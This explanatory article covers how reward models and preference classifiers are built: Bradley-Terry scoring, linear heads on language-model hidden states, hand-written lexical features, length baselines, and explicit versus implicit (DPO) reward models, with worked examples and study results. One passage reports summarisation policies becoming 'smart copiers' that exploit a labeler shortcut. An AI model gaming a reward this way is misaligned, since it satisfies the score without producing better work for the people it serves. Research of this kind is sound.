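# Building reward and preference classifiers on a language model's own representations

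## What a reward model is and where its features come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgements so that the responses people prefer get higher scores. This method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as whether an answer is helpful or a summary is good. Comparing the scores of two responses to the same prompt predicts which one a person would pick, so a reward model can also serve as a preference classifier.

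The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair holds one prompt and two responses, of which an annotator chose one and rejected the other. Annotators are usually people, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). (A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text.)

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. Good labelers used the scale differently, and ratings drifted as the texts changed. Choosing between texts requires no shared scale, and in experiments on artificial tasks, choices proved almost as useful as exact numbers. Annotators can also rank several responses at once, which saves reading time. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions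 with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

Developers use the scores mainly to rank responses and to train language models. In best-of-N, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the language model on its own top-scoring responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this as the most basic way to train with a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In all these settings, the language model that writes the responses is called the policy.

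Some related models work differently. Outcome reward models estimate whether an answer is correct, process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning, and generative judges generate a verdict as text.

### From choices to scores

Annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a single choice is evidence, but not proof, that the chosen response is better. The usual way to turn such evidence into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives the standard illustration of a contest between players, where each player has a fixed ability and chance affects every game.

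Suppose each response has a positive strength p. The model sets the probability that response i beats response j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths must stay above zero, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any number, so one writes each strength as e raised to a score r. Dividing top and bottom by the first term then gives the form in common use:

P(chosen wins) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

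If two responses have equal scores, the probability that an annotator picks the first is 50%. If the first scores 1.0 higher, the probability is about 73%. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator picks the first response.

Training finds the weights that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair, which training reduces, is −log P(chosen wins). It is log 2, or about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1.0 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1.0 lower. Each pair's effect on the score gap is proportional to 1 − P, so pairs whose chosen response already scores much higher contribute little, and pairs scored in the wrong order contribute most.

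The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's reward models reached about 72% on the choices of labelers whose work was in the training data, which is close to how often labelers agreed with each other.

The formula makes strong assumptions. Because each response gets a single number, the formula cannot represent cyclic preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also does not distinguish annotators with different tastes from one annotator whose choices are inconsistent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends reading the formula as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process".

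### Why only differences within a prompt have meaning

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the differences, the probabilities and the loss unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* states as a proposition that the amount added can vary from prompt to prompt without affecting the fit.

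A reward model's training data support comparing the scores of responses to the same prompt. If one explanation of compound interest scores 1.0 and another scores −0.5, the first will probably be preferred. If a poem about autumn scores 3.0, the data don't show that it is better than either explanation, because no annotator compared them. A score of 1.0 also doesn't mean that a response is acceptable, nor does a negative score mean that it is bad. Best-of-N only compares responses to one prompt, but a fixed cut-off across prompts, such as hiding every response that scores below zero, needs separate evidence.

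Annotators could provide that evidence by comparing responses to different prompts, though this is not standard practice. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that such comparisons would improve annotation quality on average, because the responses tend to differ more in quality and are therefore easier to tell apart.

Developers often set the zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that responses written by its labelers averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues scaled the scores as well, giving them mean 0 and variance 1. Shifting the scores leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged. Changing their spread keeps the order of the responses but alters the probabilities, so a gap of 1.0 on a rescaled reward model may no longer correspond to a probability of 73%.

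### Features, and a rule that weighs them

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't specify how to compute the score from the text. Any classifier of this kind has two parts. The first turns the text into a list of numbers, called features. The second combines the features into a score, usually by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results.

Features can come from rules that a person wrote, such as counting the words in a response or the words it shares with its prompt. Lexical features are those based on words, and they include ROUGE, which measures a summary's overlap with a reference text. Anyone can read a classifier built on hand-written features. For example, a weight of 0.2 on shared words means that each shared word adds 0.2 to the score. But these features can fail to separate a correct response from an incorrect one. Given the prompt "Which planet is the largest?", the responses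 "Jupiter is the largest planet" and "Saturn is the largest planet" both have five words and share four of them with the prompt. With only these two features, any choice of weights gives both responses the same score, so the classifier predicts a 50% chance that either one is preferred.

The alternative is to take the features from a language model. As it processes a text, a language model computes long vectors of numbers, which it ordinarily uses to predict the next word. Nobody chose what each number should represent. Training on a very large body of text shaped the vectors to help prediction, which often depends on topic, tone, grammar and fact. The vectors for the Jupiter and Saturn sentences differ, so a weighing rule can at least score them differently, though only experiment can show whether the difference corresponds to correctness. These features are harder to interpret, because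 a reader can't tell from a large weight on the 417th number alone which property of the text matters.

### The standard architecture

The language model in a reward model is called the backbone. The backbone that Ziegler and colleagues used, for example, was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights in 36 layers.

The model takes the prompt and the response as one continuous text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from the model's fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Each token becomes a vector of 1,280 numbers. Every layer then recomputes the vector at each position, using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. A text of 100 tokens produces 3,600 hidden states across the 36 layers, or about 4.6 million numbers.

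The standard design keeps only one of these hidden states, the last layer's at the last token. Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the vector at each position depends on that token and the ones before it, and only the vector at the end can reflect the whole response. Developers usually place a special end marker there. When they process texts of different lengths together, the code has to skip the filler tokens that pad the shorter ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* points out that the outputs at all other positions go unused, both in training and afterwards.

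In an ordinary language model, the last hidden state goes into an output layer that computes one number for each entry in the vocabulary, as the basis for predicting the next token. For this GPT-2 that layer is a table of 1,280 by 50,257 weights, about 64 million in all. A reward model does without it. In its place stands a head, a small function that turns the hidden state into a single number. The most common head is linear:

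r = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of 1,280 weights, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and b is a constant. The weights start out random, so before training the score carries no information about preference.

Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels b and leaves r_chosen − r_rejected = w · (h_chosen − h_rejected), where the term in brackets is the pair's difference vector. With a linear head, a preference classifier is therefore logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, applied to difference vectors. Each training pair moves w along its difference vector by an amount proportional to 1 − P. Any property that regularly separates chosen from rejected responses in the hidden states will therefore gain weight, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

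Developers can train the head alone or the backbone along with it. If the backbone is frozen, its weights stay fixed, so its features are still the ones it learned from language modelling, and only the head learns from the preference data. *OR Else* (2026) describes a small example, with a frozen Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion weights, and 8,000 preference pairs. Its head has about a million weights and is slightly more complex than a linear one because it includes an intermediate layer of 512 units. *CRISP* (2026) describes adding a linear head to each of two Qwen3 models, the larger with about four billion weights, and training the head and the whole backbone together. This training also adapts the features to the preference data.

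The design also works at a much larger scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion weights, by adding a linear head to the last layer and training on human preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry objective. One pass through the data gave the best results.

### Where the design comes from

A 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined these pieces for text. Earlier work on reinforcement learning for language had mostly used formulas such as ROUGE as the reward. Ziegler's team started from GPT-2 because a reward model "needs to understand language". The four tasks were continuing fiction in a positive tone, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. Labelers picked the best of four candidate texts. The loss used a four-option version of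 the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability of picking a text is e^r for that text divided by the sum of e^r over all four.

On the two style tasks, 5,000 such comparisons were enough. Labelers preferred continuations from a policy trained against the reward model to those of the original language model for 88% of passages on tone and 86% on description. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain. The team also trained a policy against an existing sentiment classifier fitted to Amazon reviews, and labelers preferred the policy based on human comparisons 77% of the time. As a possible explanation for why so little data was enough, the paper cites earlier evidence that models trained to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labels. If that explanation is right, the backbone already held the relevant features, and the comparisons mainly had to set their weights.

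Summarisation used up to 60,000 labels and went less well. The trained policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers". The main model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. Labelers still preferred its summaries to those written by people, 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. Copied sentences are rarely false, and the instructions did not penalise copying. The team suspected that some labelers also checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, copying had become a shortcut, a property that is correlated with preference in the training pairs but does not itself make a summary better.

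## Hand-written features: what they capture and where they fail

Building a preference classifier from hand-written features alone is a sensible first step because it takes little time and computing power. Its accuracy indicates how many of the annotators' choices can be predicted from simple properties of the text. The developer can then examine the pairs it ranks wrongly to look for what those properties leave out.

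### The main features

Most lexical features start from word counts. *Deep or Simple Models for Semantic Tagging?* (2020) describes the usual method, the bag of words. Each distinct word in the training texts gets a fixed position in a vector, and the number at that position is how often the word occurs in a given text. Developers often add counts of neighbouring word pairs, called bigrams (a run of n words is an n-gram). Counts of single words ignore order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Bigrams distinguish them because only the first contains "dog bit".

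Raw counts give a lot of influence to words that occur everywhere. Tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency) multiplies each count by a number that is larger for rarer words. One common version is:

idf(t) = log(n / df(t)) + 1

Here n is the number of texts and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. In a collection of 1,000 responses, a word in all of them has an idf of 1, and a word in only ten has an idf of about 5.6.

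ROUGE, the overlap measure for summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with its reference, ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the budget". The summary "The council rejected the budget" contains four of its five words and two of its four bigrams. "Councillors passed the spending plan" contains one of the words and none of the bigrams, so the false summary scores far higher than the true one. Despite this weakness, *RewardsOfSum* (Parnell, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2021) used ROUGE-L as the reward for training summarisers.

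Length is the simplest feature, whether counted in words, characters or tokens. The type-token ratio measures vocabulary variety by dividing the number of distinct words by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four distinct words out of five, which gives 0.8. The ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, because common words recur. A classifier that uses the ratio without also using length may therefore partly be measuring length.

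### How a linear model weighs them

Hand-written features can go into the same logistic regression on difference vectors as hidden states. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) first rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the weights comparable. If length has a weight of 0.5, a response that is one standard deviation longer than the other, and equal on every other feature, has a 62% chance of being preferred.

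A very small example makes both the method and its main weakness visible. Suppose the only training pair has the prompt "We should leave early", the chosen response "I agree" and the rejected response "I disagree". The features are word counts and all weights start at zero, so both responses score 0 and the predicted probability is 50%. The difference vector is 0 for "I", +1 for "agree" and −1 for "disagree". One training step of size 1 moves each weight by half its entry in that vector:

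| Word | Difference | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0 | 0 |
| agree | +1 | 0.5 |
| disagree | −1 | −0.5 |

"I agree" now scores 0.5 and "I disagree" scores −0.5. The gap of 1.0 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and further steps would widen the gap.

The classifier cannot rank the responses "Count me in" and "No way" to the prompt "Do you want to join us?", although a person sees at once that the first accepts and the second refuses. None of the five words in these responses occurred in training, so none has a learned weight and both responses score 0. Adding length as a feature wouldn't help, because both training responses have two words and length would also keep a weight of zero. On a larger dataset length might gain some weight, but the classifier would then rank these responses by word count, which has nothing to do with acceptance.

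The classifier also makes mistakes on words that appeared in training. "I don't disagree" scores −0.5, the same as "I disagree". A bigram feature for "don't disagree" could correct this, but only if the phrase occurred often enough in training for the classifier to learn a weight for it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million bigrams, most of which will never occur in a preference dataset. More data therefore corrects the scores of particular phrases, but the classifier still doesn't learn that different phrases can mean the same thing.

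### A direct comparison on summaries

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared features of this kind with vectors from a language model. It used human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four summaries from summarisation systems and one from a person. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1, and the paper treated their average as the correct score.

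The team measured how closely each method's scores followed the human ratings using Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The team also defined a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article, then checked what share of the summaries each method labeled good met this definition.

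For hand-written features, the team tested a method from Peyrard and Gurevych's 2018 paper, *Objective function learning to match human judgements for optimization-based summarization*. It fits a regression to human scores using many features. Some, such as ROUGE, need a reference summary, but others do not, such as a measure of how much the summary's word frequencies differ from the article's.

The competing network used BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, so the vector at its first token can reflect the whole text. The team joined the article's vector to the summary's and trained a small network with one hidden layer to produce a score from them. They kept BERT frozen because the dataset was small. They evaluated all trained methods by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The figures below for trained methods come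 from training on pairs of summaries with the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Method | Needs a reference | Correlation with ratings | Share of "good" picks that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | yes | 0.290 | 39% |
| ROUGE-2 | yes | 0.259 | 41% |
| Similarity of BERT vectors to the reference | yes | 0.312 | 44% |
| Peyrard and Gurevych's features | no | 0.175 | 27% |
| Network on BERT vectors | no | 0.505 | 56% |

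The feature-based method did worse than plain ROUGE, but it was at a disadvantage because this comparison allowed no reference summaries. Böhm and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, such methods slightly outperformed ROUGE when they could use references. But a score slightly above 0.29 would still be far below 0.505.

This result required BERT's vectors, training on human ratings and a suitable network together. Without training on human ratings, the similarity of BERT's vectors for a summary to those for the reference was hardly a better guide than ROUGE. The best trained network without BERT scored summaries by how similar their sentences were to the article's sentences and to one another. It reached a correlation of 0.396, while the same design with BERT's vectors reached only 0.325.

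The team then used the learned score as a reward in two experiments. The cleaner one took an existing system that selects sentences from an article and rewrites them, and replaced ROUGE-L with the learned score as the reward for the selection step. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but human ratings improved. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The new summary got the higher rating for 75% of the articles and the old one for 15%. The number of summaries with redundant sentences fell from six to two.

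In the other experiment, five people rated summaries that three systems made of 30 articles by only selecting sentences. The system with the learned reward averaged 2.52, and the other two averaged 2.27 and 1.66. The lowest-rated system had the highest ROUGE-1 of the three. This result is weaker evidence for the learned reward because the systems differed in more than their rewards, and the system with the learned reward also got a bonus for choosing an article's opening sentences.

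Both groups of raters were small, but ROUGE and human judgement gave opposite results each time. The learned reward did not make the summaries reliable. One article reported that the boxer Pacquiao had promised to be on time, but the summary attributed the promise to his opponent, Mayweather. The rewriting step, which the reward did not train, produced this kind of wording.

### How far simple rules get on preference pairs

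The simplest baseline for comparing two chatbot responses is to pick the longer one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this baseline's accuracy on three datasets and also trained reward models on the same datasets, starting from a language model with seven billion weights. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains answers from technical forums, and users' votes determine which answer is preferred. RLCD contains dialogue responses that a language model wrote under prompts designed to produce a better and a worse version.

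| Dataset | Always pick the longer response | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% |

On each dataset, the length rule achieves a little under half of the trained model's improvement over random guessing. An accuracy of 61.5% is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 50%, although this doesn't prove that the trained models relied on length.

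Later datasets vary in how strongly they favor longer responses. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a test set in which the chosen response is longer in 58% of pairs. In *PIKA* (2025), which uses synthetic data, a reward model chose among five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts and picked the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference between preferred and other responses in average length or average number of distinct words.

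A simple rule can also score very highly because of how researchers built the data. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at three intended levels of quality, and the outputs meant to be better were nearly always longer. Picking the longer output matches the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges match it in 66.9%, but this doesn't make length a better measure of quality than human judgment. A developer should therefore calculate the length baseline on the same pairs that the classifier will use, instead of borrowing a published figure.

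Style has some predictive value apart from length. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a logistic regression that uses only the relative frequencies of 150 function words, such as articles and prepositions, which carry almost no subject matter. It scored 0.650, 0.645 and 0.614 at separating chosen from rejected responses, where guessing would score 0.5.

For tf-idf, a useful comparison comes from news headlines. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used experiments in which the website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to randomly assigned visitors. They tested several classifiers on 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates:

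| Classifier | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tf-idf of words and bigrams | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression on vectors from a small sentence-embedding model | 74.7% |
| Logistic regression on a frozen language model with eight billion weights | 81.3% |
| The same language model, fine-tuned | 86.5% |

Word counts predicted headline clicks far better than chance, and replacing them with a frozen language model's vectors added about 12 points. These figures may not apply to reward models, because clicks measure what attracts readers, which may differ from what they would call good. The test also left out pairs with close results, and headlines are much shorter than most chatbot responses.

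Word counts come closer to language models on tasks where vocabulary largely determines the answer. *Baszta* (2026), a project on classifying unsafe Polish text, compared tf-idf features with a fine-tuned language model. On data like the training data, tf-idf averaged 0.868 across categories and the language model averaged 0.911. On a different dataset, the averages fell to 0.462 and 0.496, drops far larger than the gap between the two classifiers.

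### The case for keeping some hand-written features

Simple properties of a response matter to people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports an analysis of people's ratings of AI responses that held constant the prompt, the model that wrote the response and its position on the page. Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings. Responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings went with ratings 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers went with ratings 2.14 points lower. The model and position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all the text features raised this to 25.6%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

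Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested whether such features improve a classifier that already uses a language model's vectors. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness with about 160,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. They took ten models with between 70 million and seven billion weights and added four features to each: response length, an indicator of refusal, a toxicity score, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. The score is the usual weighted sum over the model's vector, plus a weighted sum of the four features, plus an interaction term between the features and the vector.

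Pairwise accuracy rose for all ten models, by between 7 and 11 points. The best model, a reward model built on a language model called DeBERTa, went from 72% to 83%. Adding one feature at a time to this model gave smaller gains:

| Input to the best model | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
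| Text and all four features | 83% |

These are large gains for four extra numbers, but there are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on them. The study covers one dataset and gives no error intervals, and its own analysis of the data makes the gains hard to explain. Chosen responses were on average less than three words longer than rejected ones, the refusal rate was 72–73% in both groups, and the similarity scores were almost identical. Toxicity was close to zero for most responses in both groups, with somewhat more extreme values among the rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra suggest that features which are weak alone become useful in combination. That is possible, but the four separate gains add up to 16 points and the joint gain is 11, so the accuracies don't clearly show that the features strengthen one another.

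The study is also only partly a test of hand-written features. Length is a simple count, but the toxicity and similarity scores, which helped most, come from other neural networks. Although these scores have readable names, they aren't computed by rules that a person wrote.

Other researchers have used a language model to rate responses on named qualities. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used GPT-4 to assess 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 24 such features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each one affected the annotators' choices. This method can handle "Count me in", because a language model can recognise that the phrase accepts an invitation. But a language model must assess every response, so the method loses most of the savings in computation that hand-written features offer.

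The weights on hand-written features can be hard to interpret even when the features have clear names. Two of the 24 features recorded explicit and implicit agreement with the user, and the estimates of their effects were strongly negatively correlated. According to the paper, the individual effects of these features may therefore be unreliable. A similar problem can arise with length, the number of distinct words and the number of list items, which tend to rise together. A developer who wants to interpret the weights should use a few features that overlap little.

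Hand-written features also save less computation than they once did. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed training on 10,000 samples together with evaluation on 4,000. With stored vectors from a language model as input, a method based on decision trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor and a small neural network took 28. Fine-tuning a language model with two billion weights took 4,755 seconds (about 79 minutes) on a graphics processor. Producing the vectors requires running the language model once, but if the same model writes the responses, it has already computed the vectors. Hand-written features still have a clear computational advantage when no language model is available or when there are too many texts to process with one.

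If accuracy is the only concern, there is little reason to build a preference classifier from hand-written features alone, unless vocabulary is nearly enough to predict the preference. A few of them can still be worth adding to the vectors if they raise accuracy on held-out pairs. Outside the classifier, they can serve as a baseline for it to beat and help developers look for shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts using readable rules about headings, stock phrases and differences in length.

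Explicit features also give developers some control over what a classifier uses. If the classifier has a separate weight for length, a developer can see it and set it to zero. But the language model's vectors may also contain information about length, which the head can still use.

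## Why a score read from hidden states carries over to new wordings

A word-count classifier trained on "I agree" and "I disagree" has no weight for any word in "Count me in", but a head on hidden states can score any response. The score's accuracy depends on how training sets the head's weights and on which responses the backbone represents as similar.

### How a training pair changes the head

Take a frozen backbone with a linear head w, and write d for a pair's difference vector, h_chosen − h_rejected. The pair's margin is w · d, the amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. Its Bradley-Terry loss is:

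loss = −log sigmoid(w · d)

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The derivative of −log sigmoid(z) is −sigmoid(−z), and the derivative of w · d with respect to w is d. By the chain rule, the gradient is −sigmoid(−w · d) d. A step of size η subtracts η times this gradient from the weights:

new w = w + η · sigmoid(−w · d) · d

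The factor sigmoid(−w · d) equals 1 − P, the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. This factor is always positive, so every step adds a positive multiple of d to the head.

The same step changes the score of every other response. If a response that wasn't in the training data has hidden state h, its score changes by:

η · sigmoid(−w · d) · (h · d), where h · d = h · h_chosen − h · h_rejected

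The score rises if h aligns more closely with the chosen response's vector than with the rejected one's, and falls in the opposite case. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive this expression in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and point out that the words of a response affect the change only through its hidden state. The margin between two new responses changes in proportion to the dot product of their difference vector with d, because anything their vectors have in common cancels.

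If the weights start at zero, the trained head is a weighted sum of the training pairs' difference vectors:

w = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each a is positive and sums one pair's contributions over all steps. (If the weights start at random values, those values remain as an extra term.) The margin of a new pair is therefore a weighted sum of its dot products with the training pairs. In effect, the head ranks new responses by how closely their difference resembles the differences in the training data.

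This derivation also applies to word counts, but the dot product of two word-count vectors is zero unless the texts share a word. With hidden states, two texts can have similar vectors without sharing a word, if the language model learned to represent them similarly. The head and the training rule are the same in both cases, so it is the features that let a score carry over to new wordings.

### A worked example

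Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, one for how well the response answers the question and one for its length. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such labels, but the arithmetic is the same. Three training pairs have difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The chosen response answers the question better in all three pairs, but it is longer in the first two and shorter in the third.

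With w = (0, 0), the sigmoid factor is 0.5 for every pair. One step of size 1 on the sum of the three losses gives:

w = 0.5 · [(2, 1) + (1, 1) + (1, −1)] = (2, 0.5)

The margins of the training pairs are now 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so the head ranks all three correctly. The table shows how much each training pair contributes to the margins of two new pairs. The first is a reworded pair with difference vector (1.5, 0), so the responses are equally long and the chosen one answers the question better. The second has difference vector (0.2, −1), so the chosen response is only slightly better and is shorter than the rejected one.

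| Training pair | Contribution for (1.5, 0) | Contribution for (0.2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| (1, 1) | +0.75 | −0.4 |
| (1, −1) | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Margin | 3.0 | −0.1 |

The head ranks the reworded pair correctly, with a predicted probability of 95%, even if the pair shares no words with the training responses. It ranks the other pair wrongly because it uses length as a shortcut.

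In this example, a second training step corrects the mistake. After the first step, the sigmoid factors of the three training pairs are about 0.01, 0.08 and 0.18, so the pair with the shorter chosen response influences the second step most. That step changes w to about (2.28, 0.40) and raises the margin of the wrongly ranked pair to about +0.05.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some head can rank every training pair correctly, gradient descent turns w towards the max-margin direction. This direction makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible for a given norm of w. Here it is (1, 0), which ignores length. But w turns very slowly, so a short training run can end long before it gets there.

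The correction also depends on the (1, −1) pair. Without it, w would always be a positive combination of (2, 1) and (1, 1), and every such combination gives (0.2, −1) a negative margin, so more training on those two pairs would not correct the mistake.

### A reward computed from token probabilities

To test whether reading the hidden state of the whole response makes a difference, researchers need a rival that uses the same language model and the same training pairs but computes the score in another way. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, provides one. It trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained language model then defines a reward of its own:

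r = β · log(π(response) / π_ref(response))

Here π(response) is the probability the trained model gives to the response after the prompt, π_ref(response) is the probability the model gave it before training, and β is a positive constant. A response gets a positive reward if training made it more likely. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and a model with a head an explicit one. Both can use the Bradley-Terry loss.

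Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using three language models with two to seven billion weights. They trained on one preference dataset at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on held-out pairs and in over 90% of those on the other datasets. On the other datasets, the implicit model's accuracy fell short by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

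The gap is small but hard to explain, because the two designs have so much in common. Razin and colleagues argue that the implicit model depends more on the particular tokens in the training responses.

A small example shows why it might. Suppose the model can answer a prompt with one of four tokens, and the training pair has "yes" as the chosen response and "no" as the rejected one. The hidden states are fixed, so training can change only the output layer, which has a separate list of weights for each token. The pair changes the lists for "yes" and "no" and leaves the other two alone. Suppose the change doubles the weight of "yes" relative to the unchanged tokens and halves that of "no". The four probabilities must still add up to 1, which gives these rewards when β is 1:

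| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.64 | +0.47 |
| no | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.92 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.22 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 |

"Certainly" means much the same as "yes", but its reward falls by the same amount as the reward of "never", so the implicit model can't rank the two. A head can at least score them differently, because it reads the hidden state after the response, and the two words produce different vectors there.

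### The theorem and its assumptions

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result under four assumptions:

- The hidden states stay fixed. Training changes only the head in the explicit model and only the output layer in the implicit one.
- Every response is a single token, and none of the test responses appears as a response in the training data.
- Both models can rank every training pair correctly if they have suitable weights.
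- Training uses gradient descent with sufficiently small steps.

Under these assumptions, both models eventually rank all the training pairs correctly. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, counting ties as half correct, no matter how good the backbone's hidden states are. After enough training, the head correctly ranks every test pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly.

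The guarantee for the head depends on how the backbone represents words. If the backbone represented "certainly" as similar to "no", the max-margin direction could rank "certainly" below "never", and the theorem would guarantee nothing useful. The theorem also doesn't specify how long training must continue, which could be a long time given the slow convergence in Soudry and colleagues' result.

The assumption that both models can fit the training pairs also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which an implicit model can't. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, but the model has a single adjustable parameter, α, and can only produce rewards close to α, −α and 0. If most comparisons are between the responses worth 1 and 0, the best fit has a positive α, so the model ranks the response worth 1 above the response worth 2. A linear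 head would make the same mistake if its hidden states allowed only scores of that form.

Real hidden states are much less restrictive. When they contain more numbers than there are training pairs, some head can usually rank every pair as the annotators did, including any pairs they labeled wrongly. The difference vectors of those mislabeled pairs then enter the weighted sum with the wrong sign.

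For responses longer than one token, Razin and colleagues derive how the implicit reward changes after one small training step. Every pairing of a token in the new response with a token in a training response contributes to the change. Each contribution is the dot product of two hidden states, one from each response, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. For a chosen training response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. A new response that means the same as the chosen one can therefore lose reward because it uses different words.

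### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues tested this prediction with prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They used 80 prompts for training and 40 others for testing. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, and the paraphrases used for testing expressed the same two attitudes in other words:

| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
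|---|---|---|
| Examples from training | "A truthful reply is yes"; "In my view, the answer is sure" | "Considering the statement, I say no"; "My judgement: never" |
| Paraphrases | "My response would be certainly" (or "absolutely") | "I lean toward nope" (or "not really") |

The team trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Both kinds reached an accuracy of 1 on the original responses. On the paraphrases, the explicit models again reached 1, but the implicit models reached only 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on the new ones, so they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round.

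These models differ from those in the theorem because the team trained all their weights, including the backbone's. In a separate calculation, the team used the backbones from before reward training, computed the max-margin direction from the hidden states of the training responses, and applied it to the paraphrased pairs. This direction ranked all the pairs correctly for the chat models and about 97% for the models without chat training. So the original hidden states already distinguished agreement from disagreement in a way that carried over to the new wordings.

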